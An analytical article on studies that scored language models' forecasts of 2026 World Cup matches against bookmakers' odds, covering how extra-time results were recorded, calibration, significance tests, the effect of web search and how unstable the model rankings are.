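Recording a draw as a win for the favourite lowers that match's Brier score by 2(f − d) and its log-loss by ln(f/d), where f and d are the forecast probabilities of a win for the favourite and a draw. Five such errors would explain the gap between the market's log-loss of 0.807 and the 0.844 in *LLM-SoccerArena* only if they lowered the average over 104 matches by 0.037 for log-loss and by 0.029 for the Brier score.

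1. For the Brier score, f − d must average 0.029 × 104 / (2 × 5) = 0.30.
2. For log-loss, ln(f/d) must average 0.037 × 104 / 5 = 0.77, so f is typically about 2.2 times d.
3. Both conditions hold if the favourite has about a 57% chance and the draw about 26%.

Those are ordinary probabilities for a knockout match with a clear favourite. Extra time alone can therefore account for the whole gap on both scores, though one set of odds may still have been slightly better than the other. Scoring both sets on only the 72 group matches, where extra time can't occur, would measure that difference.

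The models' scores suggest the same thing. Both studies tested Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and all three had lower log-losses in the paper by Ding, Guo and Xu. Different odds would have changed only the market's score.

### What the error changes

Correcting the results reverses one of Ding, Guo and Xu's conclusions. They report that knockout matches were more predictable than group matches, with 72% of picks correct compared with about 65%, and attribute this to mismatches created by the seeding. If the market's correct picks in the knockout rounds fall from 23 to 18, its accuracy there is 56%, compared with 67% in the group stage. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the median Brier score also got worse in each round, from 0.403 in the group stage to 0.663 in the semi-finals, although there were only two semi-finals.

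Wang and colleagues put the success rate of favourites in the round of 32 at 81%, but it falls to 69%. That is still higher than in the group stage, though by a much smaller margin.

Ding, Guo and Xu also conclude that all four models were underconfident, because their picks came true more often than their probabilities implied. Five extra correct picks among 104 matches would raise the success rate by nearly five percentage points, enough to make even a well-calibrated forecaster look underconfident. The calibration curves in *LLM-SoccerArena* show no consistent bias. The models there gave draws an average probability of 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches were draws, a gap that could easily be luck.

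Correcting the five matches could also change the ranking of the four models. Each correction adds more to the log-loss of forecasters who were more confident in the favourite. Together, the five add about 0.037 to the market's log-loss, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models. The *WC2026 Agents* file has columns for each match's outcome and how it ended, so users can correct the five matches and rescore all the forecasts. Until then, the group-stage columns are safer to read.

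### Judging forecasters by their bets

The betting results look more decisive than the scores. In the virtual bets that Ding, Guo and Xu collected, Grok gained 10.3% on the money it staked and Claude lost 18.1%, although their picks were nearly identical. Claude bet against the favourite 58% of the time and Grok 5%, so much of the difference comes from betting style.

The researchers also calculate that staking $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have made a profit of $1,041, a return of 10%. If they settled these bets using the same outcomes as the picks, the five extra-time wins inflate that profit. Changing a $100 bet from a win to a loss lowers the profit by $100 times the decimal odds, so at typical odds of about 1.7, correcting all five would remove around $850 and cut the return to about 2%.

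Even a correct return is noisy. At those odds, the standard error of the return on 104 equal bets is about eight percentage points, so the reported 10% was only a little more than one standard error above zero before any correction. Grok's bets varied in size, which usually makes the return noisier.

### Twenty-one pairs of models

The main comparison in *LLM-SoccerArena* uses the forecasts made 24 hours before kick-off and averages each model's scores over the two prompts, with and without web search. The Brier scores ranged from 0.506 for Gemini to 0.546 for Mistral.

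The researchers compared each pair of models with a sign-flip test on the difference between the two models' scores in each match. A computer reverses the signs of a random selection of these differences, averages all the differences, and repeats this 10,000 times. If the two models are equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the real average should look like one of the random ones. The p-value is the share of random averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

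The seven models form 21 pairs, and no pair differed significantly after Holm's correction. The smallest adjusted p-value was 0.055, for GPT-5.5 against Mistral. Dividing it by the 21 comparisons gives an uncorrected value of about 0.003. A researcher who had tested only those two models would have reported that GPT-5.5 was significantly better.

GPT-5.5 led Mistral by 0.029 and Gemini led Mistral by 0.040, but GPT-5.5's lead had the smaller p-value. Gemini's forecasts evidently differed from Mistral's less consistently, so its lead had a larger standard error.

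The seven models may still differ in quality, since 104 matches are too few to detect small gaps. Their probabilities were also very similar, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.943. Averaging all seven forecasts improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047.

### What web search added

Web search lowered the models' average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512, an improvement of 0.023 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.040, adjusted p = 0.045).

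This was easier to detect than a gap between two models because each match's paired difference averages over seven models and two prompts, which removes some of the noise. The researchers also corrected for multiple comparisons separately here, rather than including this test with the 21 model pairs. The result is barely significant, but it doesn't depend on any one match, since the improvement stays between 0.021 and 0.025 whichever match is left out.

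The models searched in 84.5% of the forecasts where they had the search tool, and one model searched in fewer than half of its forecasts. The researchers still compared all the forecasts with search available against all those without it. This is the safer design, because the matches a model searches for may be unusually easy or hard to forecast.

Some of the gain probably came from reading the odds. The models' explanations mentioned betting markets 60 percentage points more often with web search. In the other study, Ding, Guo and Xu also found that match forecasts followed the market closely, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between each model's probability for the first-named side and the market's. If a model has looked up the odds and scores about as well as they do, its score is weak evidence of football knowledge. The forecasts made without search are better evidence, and their Brier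 score of 0.535 was much better than the 0.667 for giving every outcome a probability of one third.

Forecasting two hours before kick-off instead of 24 hours before improved the Brier score of the forecasts with web search by only 0.002, even though team news usually arrives between those times.

### Did any model match the bookmakers?

The fairest comparison with the market in *LLM-SoccerArena* uses forecasts made with web search two hours before kick-off. The last column of the table rates each forecaster on the scale where the base rates score 0% and the market scores 100%. The base rates are MacKay's World Cup figures of 38%, 24% and 38%, which have a log-loss of 1.096 on a tournament with 29 draws.

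| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | Log-loss | Share of the market's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 63.5% | 0.497 | 0.842 | 101% |
| Closing odds | 63.5% | 0.498 | 0.844 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.4% | 0.500 | 0.846 | 99% |
| Average of the seven models | 64.4% | 0.507 | 0.857 | 95% |
| DeepSeek | 63.5% | 0.506 | 0.859 | 94% |
| Grok | 62.5% | 0.511 | 0.865 | 92% |
| Claude | 61.5% | 0.517 | 0.871 | 89% |
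| Mistral | 65.9% | 0.518 | 0.875 | 88% |
| Qwen | 60.1% | 0.529 | 0.888 | 83% |

Mistral ranked first in the tournament by accuracy, ahead of the closing odds, but its log-loss was worse than that of every other forecaster except Qwen.

Gemini's Brier score was 0.001 better than the market's, with a 95% interval for the paired difference from −0.006 to 0.008. Gemini therefore did about as well as the closing odds at this World Cup, with no evidence that it did better. The interval for Gemini's own Brier score, from 0.423 to 0.582, is 11 times as wide as the one for the paired difference. Gemini's forecasts were submitted two hours before the closing odds, so they were based on slightly less information.

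The shares are higher than the 81% that Pitcan's goals model achieved in Serie A, but his model used only match scores, while the language models had access to the odds.

### The same models in a different order

All three studies include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the differences between these models were large, the studies should rank them in the same order.

| Model | Ding, Guo and Xu: accuracy | Ding, Guo and Xu: log-loss | *LLM-SoccerArena*: accuracy | *LLM-SoccerArena*: log-loss | Wang and colleagues: accuracy |
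|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.3% | 0.806 | 61.5% | 0.871 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.3% | 0.814 | 64.4% | 0.846 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.820 | 63.5% | 0.842 | 61.5% |

Two of the studies rank the models by log-loss in exactly opposite orders. By accuracy, GPT-5.5 came first in two studies and Claude in the third. The prompts, the timing and the treatment of extra time all differed, so chance may not be the only reason the rankings disagree. But a buyer who chose a model from any one of these tables would be relying on a ranking that the other two don't support.

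Even within one study, the ranking can depend on the scoring system. Wang and colleagues awarded points for seven kinds of bet, and Claude won with 897 points, ahead of Seed with 853 and GPT-5.5 with 845. When they resampled the 104 matches, Claude came first in only 54% of the samples. They also totaled the same answers in five ways, for example by counting only the second half of the tournament or giving every match day equal weight. Claude came first in three of the five rankings, and Seed and GPT-5.5 in one each.

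### A press report read by accuracy alone

One press report covered 12 Chinese models tested in June and July 2026. They were right in 65.7% of 1,200 forecasts, compared with 58.9% for the public. If the forecasts were independent, the standard error of the models' accuracy would be 1.4 percentage points, and their 6.8-point lead would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the 1,200 calls cover only 100 matches, each counted 12 times, and when a favourite loses, most of the models are wrong at once. Over 100 matches, a single forecaster's accuracy has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. The lead over the public could still be real, but testing it requires the picks for each match.

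The public's figure is also a weak baseline. Someone who makes one pick in each of 100 matches gets a whole-number percentage, so 58.9% must be an average over many people or come from a different set of matches. An average fan backs some outsiders out of loyalty or hope. The public's most popular pick in each match would be a fairer baseline and would probably do better. The obvious benchmark is the bookmaker's favourite, which correctly predicted the 90-minute result in about 63% of the tournament's matches. The models' lead over that benchmark is only two or three matches in a hundred.

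All 12 models picked the wrong result in the same 15 matches, and 11 of those were draws, which even a good forecaster rarely picks. Log-loss would still distinguish between the models by the probabilities they gave to those draws. A model that gave each draw 32% would have a log-loss of 1.14 on the 11 matches, against 1.90 for one that gave each 15%, although neither would have a correct pick.
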